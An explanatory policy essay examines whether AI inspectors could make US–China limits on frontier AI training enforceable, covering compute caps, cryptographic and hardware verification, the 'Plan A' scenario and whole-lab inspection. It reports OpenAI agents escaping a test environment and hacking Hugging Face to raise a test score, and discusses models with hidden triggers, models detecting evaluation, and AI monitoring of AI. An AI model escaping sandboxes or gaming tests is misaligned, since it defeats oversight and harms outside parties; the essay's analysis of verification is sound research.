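# Would AI-enabled verification make limits on frontier AI development enforceable?

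## What a limit on AI development is, and what enforcing it takes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For several years, researchers, company staff and politicians have proposed international limits on how fast or how far that work may go. Under any such limit, a government that holds back its own AI industry wants to know that rival governments are doing the same, but the best evidence is inside data centers and laboratories full of commercial and military secrets. Some researchers think AI systems trusted by both sides could examine this secret evidence and report only whether its owner has kept to the agreement.

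Developers produce a frontier model in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, over weeks or months. Running the finished model is inference, and most chips that can do inference can also train. Compute is the common word for the chips and processing time that both activities use. The total work of a training run is a count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

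total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a training run at a site with 50,000 of these chips achieves 40 percent of that rate, it does 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after 58 days.

Most proposals start from compute because chips are easier to see and count than data or algorithms, and harder to copy. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing resources used for frontier training have roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The proposals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cover only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips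 for several months, and exclude smaller clusters and consumer hardware. Someone who runs a dangerous finished model on a few chips may therefore escape notice.

A state that limits only its own AI development weakens its industry and still faces the hazards of systems developed elsewhere. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare such situations to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from mutual restraint but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If each state can see whether the other complies, it can make its own restraint conditional on the other's, although the temptation to race ahead remains.

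The parties must also all gain from the limit, because no inspection technique can give them a reason to accept it otherwise. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a large lead in frontier AI would bring a lasting advantage, the leader has little reason to accept even monitoring.

### Five kinds of limit

Proposed limits on AI development range from a duty to disclose a training run to a complete ban. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western co-authors, examines how governance goals can be turned into concrete, checkable claims. The five limits below differ considerably in how easily this can be done.

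The weakest limit is a requirement to give advance notice. A developer may train what it likes but must announce any run above an agreed size beforehand. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, the developer notifies its government or an international body, and the company supplying the compute checks for that notice before granting access. Daley examines a US–China version in which a run above the threshold is a breach unless the parties have declared and monitored it. He thinks two governments might want this even while competing, because it would make surprises less damaging.

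A compute cap goes further by barring any training run that uses more than an agreed number of FLOP. It is the most directly measurable limit, but it measures only an input. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow models that once needed 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can also get new abilities from an existing model without another training run, by letting it reason for longer at inference.

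A ban on automated AI research would forbid companies to let AI systems take over the design and training of their successors. It would be meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models builds the next one faster than people could. Such a ban concerns how models are used, so the size of a training run doesn't show whether a company is complying. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, lists some claims that come close to showing compliance, such as that the model a company uses for internal AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Negotiators would also find it hard to decide how much help from a machine counts as automation, since Anthropic's researchers reported in June 2026 that its Claude models already wrote most of the code merged into the company's codebase.

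A cap on capabilities forbids systems that can do certain things, however little compute went into them. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* and signed by over 50,000 people, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Other schemes make a pause depend on test results. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Both approaches depend on good tests, and MIRI judges that in 2026 capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

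A full pause is an agreed halt to a whole class of AI development, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for such a pause. It argues for stopping on the grounds that nobody can edit a model's weights to give it a chosen goal, and that current training methods do not reliably produce systems that would leave humans in charge.

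A stronger limit can be easier to check. During a pause on all large training runs, a checker only has to establish that one took place. Under a compute cap, the checker has to measure how much compute the run used, and under a capability cap, they have to interpret test results. But a pause also gives a lone cheat the most to gain, because everyone else has stopped. Even a rule that everyone follows may be the wrong one. Baker and colleagues note that proving a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train doesn't show whether that threshold addresses the danger.

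### One breach at a declared site

Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each lists its large data centers and opens them to verification, which makes them declared sites. One of these sites holds the 50,000 chips from the earlier example. The chips run continuously for 90 days and perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

Monitoring means collecting evidence about this, such as power readings, network traffic and the cluster's job log. Satellites and signals intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means, need no permission and could show that the site was busy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates these from methods that need the suspected state's approval and from methods that need rules about the hardware itself.

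Verification means judging whether the evidence shows a breach. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines its mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules. Here the operator might say that the chips trained two separate models at 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, both legal. Power readings cannot refute that, so a person or a machine has to examine the code and the data that passed between the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network record evidence, and physically separate machines with no outside connection later evaluate random samples of it.

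Attribution means establishing who is responsible. A site's owner may rent chips to dozens of customers, and a customer may spread one training run over several companies or countries so that no single site exceeds the cap. Daley treats that as a different problem from finding a hidden cluster. The parties to the agreement are states, so they would also need a rule for when a government is responsible for what a private customer did.

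Enforcement follows verification. It means imposing consequences that make violations unattractive, or physically preventing them, for example with chips that block forbidden workloads. The nuclear system separates enforcement from inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply and, as Baker and colleagues describe, refers apparent non-compliance to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Inspectors can therefore do their work faultlessly and the violation can still go unpunished. Within one country, a regulator could fine a company or close its site, backed by courts and police, but no comparable authority stands above the United States and China.

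The example assumes the site was on the list. A covert project is hidden from the verification system, usually outside declared sites, so inspectors have no logs to read.

### What an AI inspector is

An AI inspector is an AI system that examines a party's code, logs, models or facilities and reports to the other parties on that party's compliance. Power meters and chips that sign records of their own activity are not AI inspectors, though both could supply one with evidence.

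AI-enabled verification could draw on a very broad range of records. AI companies already keep logs of experiments and of the jobs that staff submit to their clusters. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving inspectors read-only access to these logs and to company communications, and letting them direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the material for possible violations. People would still review what the agents flag, whereas a more ambitious AI inspector would itself decide whether a violation had occurred.

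AI-enabled verification differs from simpler tools in that it can exercise judgment. A simpler tool can add up computing operations, but deciding whether two jobs on a cluster were really one training run, or whether a program that tunes other programs amounts to automated AI research, requires reading code and messages and weighing explanations that may be false.

The output has to be narrow, or the inspected state gains nothing from the arrangement. An article in Lawfare describes an idea from cryptography in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the result, with assurance that the right code ran on the right data. For an AI inspector, the agreed code would include a model, and the result for each site and period might be that the party complied, that it did not, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A fuller explanation makes the result more persuasive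 but also reveals more of the state's secrets.

An inspector that belongs to neither side would also be unusual. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, a study of 31 agreements, found that one party inspected the other in 58 of the 61 inspection mechanisms in bilateral treaties.

### The conditions for enforceability

For an AI inspector to make a limit between states enforceable, five things have to hold together.

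1. The states admit it. They give it access to sites, logs and models in enough detail for it to reach a finding.
2. It covers enough of the world's compute. What remains outside must be too little to produce a forbidden model in any useful time. A hidden site with 5,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the earlier example, would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the same efficiency, and less if algorithms improve.
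3. The parties accept its findings. Both have to believe that nobody has tampered with it, and the states whose cooperation any penalty needs have to believe it too.
4. A response follows. The cost a violator can expect has to exceed what it can expect to gain.
5. All this happens in time. The system has to be in place before the development it is meant to govern, and each violation has to meet a response before it reaches its goal. A violation that gets there first is a breakout.

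In the example, the run passes the cap on day 58 and ends on day 90, which leaves 32 days to notice it, judge it, attribute it and act. After that, the weights exist and someone can copy them. Daley writes that a regime which detects the run only then "provides information, not a warning."

The argument fails if any of the five conditions fails. Perfect inspection of every declared site does nothing about a covert project large enough to matter, and proving a breach deters nobody if the breach goes unpunished. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent. The true figure could be higher because the conditions are probably not independent. For example, a state that admits the inspector in good faith is also more likely to accept its findings. Even so, confidence in the software alone does not establish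 that all five hold. A limit that fails the test may still be worth having, as advance notice is, but it would be wrong to call it enforceable.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to harden its defenses (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

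A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and institutions for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

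The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that those he had talked to want the option of a pause, not a pause itself. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count of 1,095 signatures among roughly 26,000 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is 4 percent overall, though Anthropic's share was much higher, at nearly 10 percent. The statement carried weight because people senior enough to decide what the companies train had said publicly that they might need a way to slow down and did not have one.

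A more specific request came in August, when the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that CAISI, the US government's AI standards center, lead a consortium with industry to prototype verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. In September, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe. Governments made less progress with one another. By mid-November, a US–China channel for reporting serious AI incidents was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

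## The argument that AI inspectors would make limits enforceable

The staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted rival companies and countries to have a way to slow down together. Supporters of AI inspectors believe these systems can provide one by removing much of states' reason for keeping inspectors out. An inspector could use a laboratory's code and logs to check whether it was keeping to a compute cap, but a rival could use them to build a better model. This transparency–security trade-off is severe with human inspectors, who cannot forget what they have read. An AI inspector could read everything, give a one-word answer and keep no memory of what it read. States that trust such an arrangement should then allow deeper checks, which would catch more cheating. A government that expects to find out if its rival cheats can risk holding back.

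Several authors have contributed to this argument, though some hold only part of it. Scher and Thiergart briefly suggest its central idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which is that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate one country's models for another. The system could verify complex properties in zero knowledge, so the other country would learn only whether a claim is true. They think this would be very useful, but only if AI technology develops favorably.

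### What an AI inspector could do that a person cannot

An AI system can read much more than a team of people. Suppose a careful human reviewer reads 300 lines of code an hour and a laboratory has two million lines. One reading would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three working years, and by then the laboratory would have rewritten much of the code. Copies of a model working in parallel could finish within a day and start again whenever the code changed.

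Reading more also makes random checks more powerful. If a fraction *f* of a site's records belongs to a forbidden training run, and an inspector reads *n* records chosen at random, then

chance of seeing at least one forbidden record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose one record in a thousand shows forbidden activity. Human inspectors who read 100 records would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one, while an AI inspector that reads 10,000 would have a better than 99.99 percent chance.

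Reading a forbidden record only helps if the inspector recognizes it as forbidden. A state that plans to cheat would probably disguise all its forbidden jobs in the same way, and if the disguise fools the model once, it will keep fooling it. Reading more records therefore works best against careless cheats. Against a well-prepared one, the parties would do better to add a second AI inspector trained by different people on different data, since it might not miss the same things.

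The next advantage is that an AI inspector can be erased. A human inspector's government can question them for years after they go home, but the host can keep an AI inspector's hardware on its own territory and wipe or destroy it after each report. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* (Shumailov et al., 2025) makes the general case. Parties who distrust each other have traditionally relied on a trusted intermediary or a cryptographic protocol, and the protocols become impractical for large and complicated tasks. The paper proposes that a capable model could serve as the intermediary if it keeps nothing between tasks, works under fixed limits on its inputs and outputs, and runs in an environment that controls where information flows.

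The cryptographic approach that Lawfare describes gives a firmer guarantee, but someone has to write the compliance test as code beforehand. That is very hard when the test must determine, for example, whether two jobs were really one training run. An AI model can try to determine this, but then the parties must trust its judgment as well as the mathematics.

The parties can also restrict what the inspector reports. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which Eric Drexler co-wrote, describes this as a bundling problem, in which people often cannot share the one fact somebody needs without also sharing many others. The paper uses "structured transparency" to mean arrangements that reveal the needed fact and withhold the rest. For AI agreements, the needed facts can be very narrow. For example, one claim Amodo lists is that certain compute is doing inference and no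 training.

An inspector restricted to three answers (complied, did not comply, inconclusive) can leak at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information per answer. A thousand answers carry about 1,600 bits, roughly as much as two or three lines of text. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so leaking them would take about ten trillion answers. This limit holds even if one side has secretly rigged the inspector to leak, as long as information can leave only through the answers and their timing is fixed.

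A one-bit answer can still reveal a valuable secret, such as whether a laboratory uses a particular training method. The agreement therefore has to specify which questions the inspector may be asked, as well as which answers it may give. Limiting the answers protects the host's secrets from a bad inspector, but it doesn't make the answers true. The rival still has to worry that the host has found a way to make the inspector answer "complied" every time.

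Because of that worry, supporters also stress that both sides can examine the inspector beforehand. The parties can run a model through thousands of fake laboratories and count the violations it misses, which they could not do with a human inspector. If they plant 3,000 violations and the model catches all of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand violations of the kinds they planted. They can then record a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number in its weights, and use it at every inspection to check that the model is the one they tested.

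The statistics cover only the kinds of violation the testers thought of. They also cannot rule out that a model behaves well in every test but differently when it meets a hidden signal. It is also somewhat odd to rely on an AI system to police a limit that exists because people do not fully trust AI systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment to improve their score.

The best reply for the optimist is that an inspector need not be a frontier model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) makes a similar distinction between current and future systems. It says that designing the AI systems of its time to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements, is probably feasible with a few years of research and substantial effort, but that doing so for future systems might be extremely difficult,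 much like the general problem of making AI do what people intend. An older, well-understood model could therefore be the safer choice of inspector, but it would have to detect violations disguised with the help of a laboratory's newest models.

### One question at one laboratory

The 50,000-chip data center from the earlier example shows what such an inspection might involve. Its operator claims that the site's 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations went into two separate models, each below the cap of 10²⁶. If the treaty counts any training that starts from an earlier model's weights as part of the same run, the inspector only has to determine whether the second job started from the weights the first one produced. If it did, the two jobs were one run that exceeded the cap by 60 percent.

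1. **Agreement.** Before any inspection, the two governments settle the wording of the question, the records it covers and the permitted answers, which here are "yes", "no" and "inconclusive". They choose a model, test it on planted violations and record its hash.

2. **Recording.** While the jobs run, devices on the data center's cables compute hashes of everything that enters or leaves. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose this method. The rival receives only the hashes, which reveal nothing practical about the data, and the operator keeps the data itself. The devices sit between the cluster and the outside world, so this example assumes that the laboratory stores its finished weights outside the cluster. Weights that never left it would cross no monitored cable.

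3. **Challenge.** The rival picks the periods it wants to examine, including the end of the first job and the start of the second. Under the design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the operator must then bring the original data for those periods into a secure evaluation environment. If the operator has changed or replaced a file, its hash no longer matches the one recorded at the time.

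4. **Loading.** Staff from both sides load the inspector onto machines with no outside connection and confirm its hash.

5. **Reading.** The laboratory's documents describe the second job as a fresh start. Its code, however, loads a very large file labeled as statistics about the training data. The inspector notices that the file has exactly the same structure as the first model's weights, and that the program copies its contents into the second model before training begins. It reruns a small part of the second job from that starting point and gets the numbers that the original job produced.

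6. **Answer.** The inspector answers "yes". Both sides check that nothing else is in the message, and they release it at a fixed hour so that the time the inspector took reveals nothing.

7. **Erasure.** Staff wipe the machines or destroy their storage. The operator must keep the original files, and the recorded hashes still bind it to them if it wants to contest the answer.

The fifth step is the reason for using an AI. A simple program could search for files labeled as weights, but a dishonest operator would avoid that label. A human expert could spot the trick, but would also learn the laboratory's training methods.

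This procedure needs computing infrastructure that both sides trust, and researchers disagree about how hard that is to build. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". Nvidia hardware already offers trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip designed to run only approved code and hide the data from outsiders, but the two warn that current chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that checking AI development in data centers could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme they describe combines special-purpose monitoring hardware with a mutually verified data center for privacy-preserving computations.

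*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a design meant to avoid the problem, in which the parties need to trust only simple analog components that both can inspect. They guard against tampering elsewhere by repeating computations and comparing the results. In the example, each government could run its own copy of the inspector on its own computer inside the sealed room, and an answer would leave the room only if both copies produced it.

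Comparing the two copies' outputs would expose a rigged computer, as long as the parties had set up the software to give identical results on identical inputs. It would not expose a flaw in the model, because both copies would make the same mistake and their agreement would look like confirmation. With this design, the parties would need less trust in each other's chips but just as much in the inspector's judgment.

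### How a trusted answer could lead to restraint

Suppose the technology works. The optimist still has to show that governments would behave differently because of it.

The next step in the argument is that states would admit an AI inspector to places they would never open to a foreign official. As Lawfare points out, competition limits what states and companies are willing to reveal, and private computation would relax that limit. This is persuasive to the extent that states keep inspectors out for fear of losing secrets. A government that simply does not want a binding limit would need another excuse. Its refusal would then be better evidence that it doesn't want a limit than it is today, when any government can plausibly say that inspection is too intrusive.

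Deeper access would raise the chance of detection, and a simple model shows how that could change the decision to cheat. Let G be what a state gains if it cheats successfully and L what it loses if it is punished. Let *p* be the chance that the other parties detect the violation in time, and *r* the chance that they respond if they do. A state that weighs only the expected gain and loss does better by complying when

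p × r > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, *p* × *r* has to exceed 50 percent to deter cheating. Suppose satellites and power readings give a 30 percent chance of detecting the disguised run, and an AI inspector raises that to 80 percent. If the other parties always respond, adding the inspector turns the expected gain from cheating into an expected loss. This is the strongest form of the optimist's case, because the inspector alone changes the rational choice.

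The result also depends on how often the parties respond and how much a state could gain by cheating. If the parties respond only half the time, *p* × *r* falls to 40 percent and cheating is again the better choice. A state that expects to gain nine times what it could lose will cheat unless the chance of detection and response is above 90 percent. AI inspectors would therefore help most with limits whose violation brings a modest lead, and least with a pause just short of automated AI research, where a state that cheated successfully might hope for a permanent advantage.

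A state that catches its rival exceeding the cap can respond by no longer observing the cap itself, which requires no formal penalty, court ruling or Security Council vote. This threat is more believable than a promise of sanctions because the state has a clear interest in carrying it out. It deters cheating only if the rival values the agreement and the state can still catch up.

Inspection can also support restraint by reassuring governments that already want to comply. Many of them may fear being deceived more than they want to deceive, and for them regular reports that the others had complied could matter more than the threat of punishment. Scher and Thiergart write that effective verification mechanisms could be a catalyst for international agreements, as they have been before. In such cases inspection would make an agreement possible as well as harder to break.

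### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for a verified US–China slowdown. In its announcement, the group stresses that the scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the plan works. Its writer contributed some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, and he has recommended grants to organizations building the verification technology. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart it when they have reason to. Each of the two governments assumes the other will cheat if it can. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate all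 but about 1.5 percent of existing chips (by the project's estimate), and move them to licensed data centers called whitesites, which each country's auditors may inspect.

Private companies keep training models at these sites, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans. They then use these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, before anyone builds something more capable.

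Plan A's deal aims to ban runaway intelligence explosions, meaning unchecked recursive self-improvement, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), which summarizes an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and all the others could verify what was happening. Kokotajlo compares this to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, whereas a conventional treaty would leave each government to carry out the terms alone.

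The table sets out who or what performs the main tasks in the plan, as Astral Codex Ten describes them.

| Task | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|
| Sending new chips only to licensed customers | Chip companies and factories, under orders from both governments and with auditors and inspectors on site |
| Finding existing chips | People who trace them through customer records and look for large data centers, which are hard to hide |
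| Showing what happens inside whitesites | Monitoring technology installed in the data centers |
| Making sure nobody has tampered with that technology | Human auditors from the other country |
| Raising the ceiling on capabilities | The two governments |
| Watching the AI systems at whitesites for suspicious behavior | AI systems from other companies and countries, which pass anything suspicious to human monitors |
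| Testing whether an AI system could escape | People, together with AI systems that play the part of misaligned ones |
| Holding the final say over nuclear weapons and similar powers, from about 2040 | AI systems that people have become very certain are aligned |

In Plan A, people and hardware do most of the verification. AI systems monitor other AI systems mainly to stop them from escaping or causing harm. Catching a government that lies about a training run is a different job, although a rival's AI would be well placed to do both if it could already see everything at a whitesite. Plan A therefore gives the optimistic argument less support than it might seem to. It calls for verification strong enough for two countries that expect each other to cheat, but does not make that depend on an AI inspector's verdict.

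Plan A also takes a different approach to secrets. One of the four principles that Kokotajlo gives in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox is "total research transparency". AI companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while their customers' conversations would stay private. If companies did this, an AI inspector would have few research secrets to protect. Its remaining use would be to check the computers that serve customers without exposing what those customers had written. The case for an AI inspector therefore gets stronger the more a company or government insists on keeping its research secret.

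The plan's other principles are to buy time, to spread AI's benefits broadly and to keep the progress reversible. They also make cheating less attractive, mostly by reducing what a cheat could gain. If everyone can see the research, other countries and companies catch up, and a secret project gains less of a lead. Kokotajlo also proposes destroying the data centers built after the deal if it breaks down. Otherwise, the parties could restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when they agreed to stop. In the inequality above, these measures lower G while an AI inspector raises *p*, and a plan could use both.

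Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centers that countries could declare. The initial monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars and might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. These are the project's own figures. If they are right, money would probably not be the main obstacle, since data center builders already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Rodriguez and Cox nevertheless give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

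### Which premises are technical and which are political

Engineers could test several of the argument's premises without waiting for a treaty. They could hide a forbidden training run in a real codebase and see whether a model finds it, then measure how often the model succeeds after a skilled team improves the disguise. They could build the sealed room and pay experts to try to smuggle information out of it. They could check whether any information survives erasure. Two companies in one country could run all of these trials together, and they would learn from any failure what to fix.

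The premise that both sides can examine the inspector beforehand is partly technical and partly political. A test can measure how many planted violations a model misses, but the two governments must decide how many misses to accept and whether to believe that the other has disclosed every weakness it knows of. Each will rely on its own intelligence services to judge this, and services that are better at hiding flaws in software are less likely to believe that a rival has hidden none.

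The remaining premises are political. The optimist assumes that states refuse inspection mainly to protect secrets, that they would act on a proven violation, and that they would prefer mutual restraint to a chance of winning. A better inspector cannot make any of these true. Scher and Thiergart openly assume from the start that key decision-makers are committed to international cooperation, so their conclusion that many agreements could be verified does not show that verification would produce that commitment. Their remark about a catalyst comes closer to that claim but is much weaker.

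Even governments that both fear uncontrolled AI may disagree about the terms of a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that they would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the capability thresholds and who inspects facilities linked to the military. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks those concessions would make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. An AI inspector could report accurately on compliance with either deal, but that would not give either government a reason to accept the terms.

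## How much could be verified without AI inspectors

Not everyone who wants a slowdown accepts the optimistic argument's assumption that an AI inspector would supply something existing methods lack. Some think people with building passes and read-only logins could check even quite detailed limits today. Others would rely on chip registers, power meters and repeated calculations. If they are right, AI inspectors might make verification cheaper or less intrusive, but the lack of them is not what prevents a limit.

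### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers makes the most direct case for verification without new technology, in a proposal it calls whole-lab inspection. American inspectors would work inside China's leading AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside America's. They would sit beside the staff, question them about their work and examine the machines in person. They would also have read-only access to code, messages, experiment logs and records of chip use, so they could see about as much as the company's own head of information security. The companies would have to build very little. According to AI Frontiers, most already record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data.

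With that access, inspectors could check more than the size of a training run. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, they would start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether each was research into stronger models. They could limit how long AI agents work on their own, track how much compute the company uses to run models internally, and make sure no AI system starts a training run or approves a release. They could also limit post-training, when developers take a model already trained on a huge body of text and train it further on particular skills. To do this, inspectors would measure how much the model improved and look at which skills the training data targets.

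One weakness is that the inspected company produces most of the records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. A company with its government's help could hold forbidden conversations on other systems, or remove entries from a log before the inspectors read it. On-site inspection makes this harder, because inspectors can ask to see the machines a log describes, and many employees would have to keep the same secret. But inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them, so whole-lab inspection still needs a way to tie the records to the hardware.

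Checking the largest jobs first also makes it easier to cheat with small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing power. That is less than 0.02 percent of the total at a site with 50,000 chips. Inspectors would still catch some cheating, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a company would eventually have to test its best ones in runs large enough for inspectors to notice.

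Limits on post-training depend on measuring what a model can do. Scher points out that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. An unexpected jump in test scores would therefore justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove a violation. Drawing up a list of harmless skills is also hard. AI Frontiers would permit training in formally verified code, software with a mathematical proof that it works as specified, but a model that gets better at writing such code may well get better at AI research too.

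### What leaked secrets would cost

Foreign inspectors with this much access would learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers acknowledges this but argues that it would do little harm, because rival governments can steal the secrets anyway. Staff move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide chat. A government can bribe or threaten an employee, attack a company's networking software, or hide spyware in equipment before delivery. Scher supports part of this argument. He thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state, and that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

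Theft is still slower and less complete than inspection. A spy may bring home an old method, or only part of one, and the spy's government can't be sure it is genuine. An inspector reads the current version and can ask the person who wrote it to explain. Suppose theft alone would leave the rival nine months behind, and inspection would reduce that to one month. The leader would give up eight months of its lead by admitting inspectors, and would not get them back if the agreement collapsed. The loss matters much less while the agreement holds, because neither side may use the methods to build a stronger model. The leader's level of concern therefore depends largely on how long it expects the agreement to last.

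Inspectors might also see secrets other than research methods, such as customers' conversations, work for the armed forces, and the security measures that protect a model's weights. They probably could not leave with the weights, which can take up terabytes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this size may make unauthorized copying somewhat easier to detect than it is for smaller files. But an inspector who has studied the defenses could help someone else get past them later. AI Frontiers' argument is strong for research methods at commercial laboratories but much weaker for military work, where a government may care more about hiding what it uses AI for than how it trained the model.

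### Whether only political will is lacking

AI Frontiers concludes that a global slowdown is "just a question of political will." Its main precedent is nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. This shows that rivals will sometimes admit inspectors to extremely sensitive places. It is weaker evidence that inspectors could do the job at an AI company, where checking a ban on automated research would require them to work out the purpose of what thousands of people and programs are doing, rather than recognize and count objects.

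The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It classes rules on data center computations as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Much of the disagreement comes from the report's deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread a training run over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even this work without exposing it.

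AI Frontiers drops the requirement to protect secrets, at least for companies. Willingness to share secrets and verification technology can therefore partly substitute for each other. Governments that would let each other read their laboratories' messages could start with human inspectors and login access, while those that insist on secrecy have to wait for better tools. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues assume that governments will not trust each other very far, and recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology.

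There is little sign yet that the United States or China would accept whole-lab inspection. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) quotes a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said that AI is developing too fast. Many of them could support a slowdown and still object to Chinese inspectors inside OpenAI. Neither country's regulations require whole-lab inspection even by domestic inspectors. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao compares Chinese rules with a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to give independent evaluators continuing access to training inside the company. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory, and American regulations do not require what Amodei proposes.

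### Chips, repeated calculations and sensors

Shih and colleagues distinguish three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based (such as whole-lab inspection), proof-based and infrastructure-based. The last two rely more on mathematics and equipment for evidence that is harder for a host to falsify than an employee's testimony. They write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and the American, Chinese and other co-authors want governments and companies to help test them.

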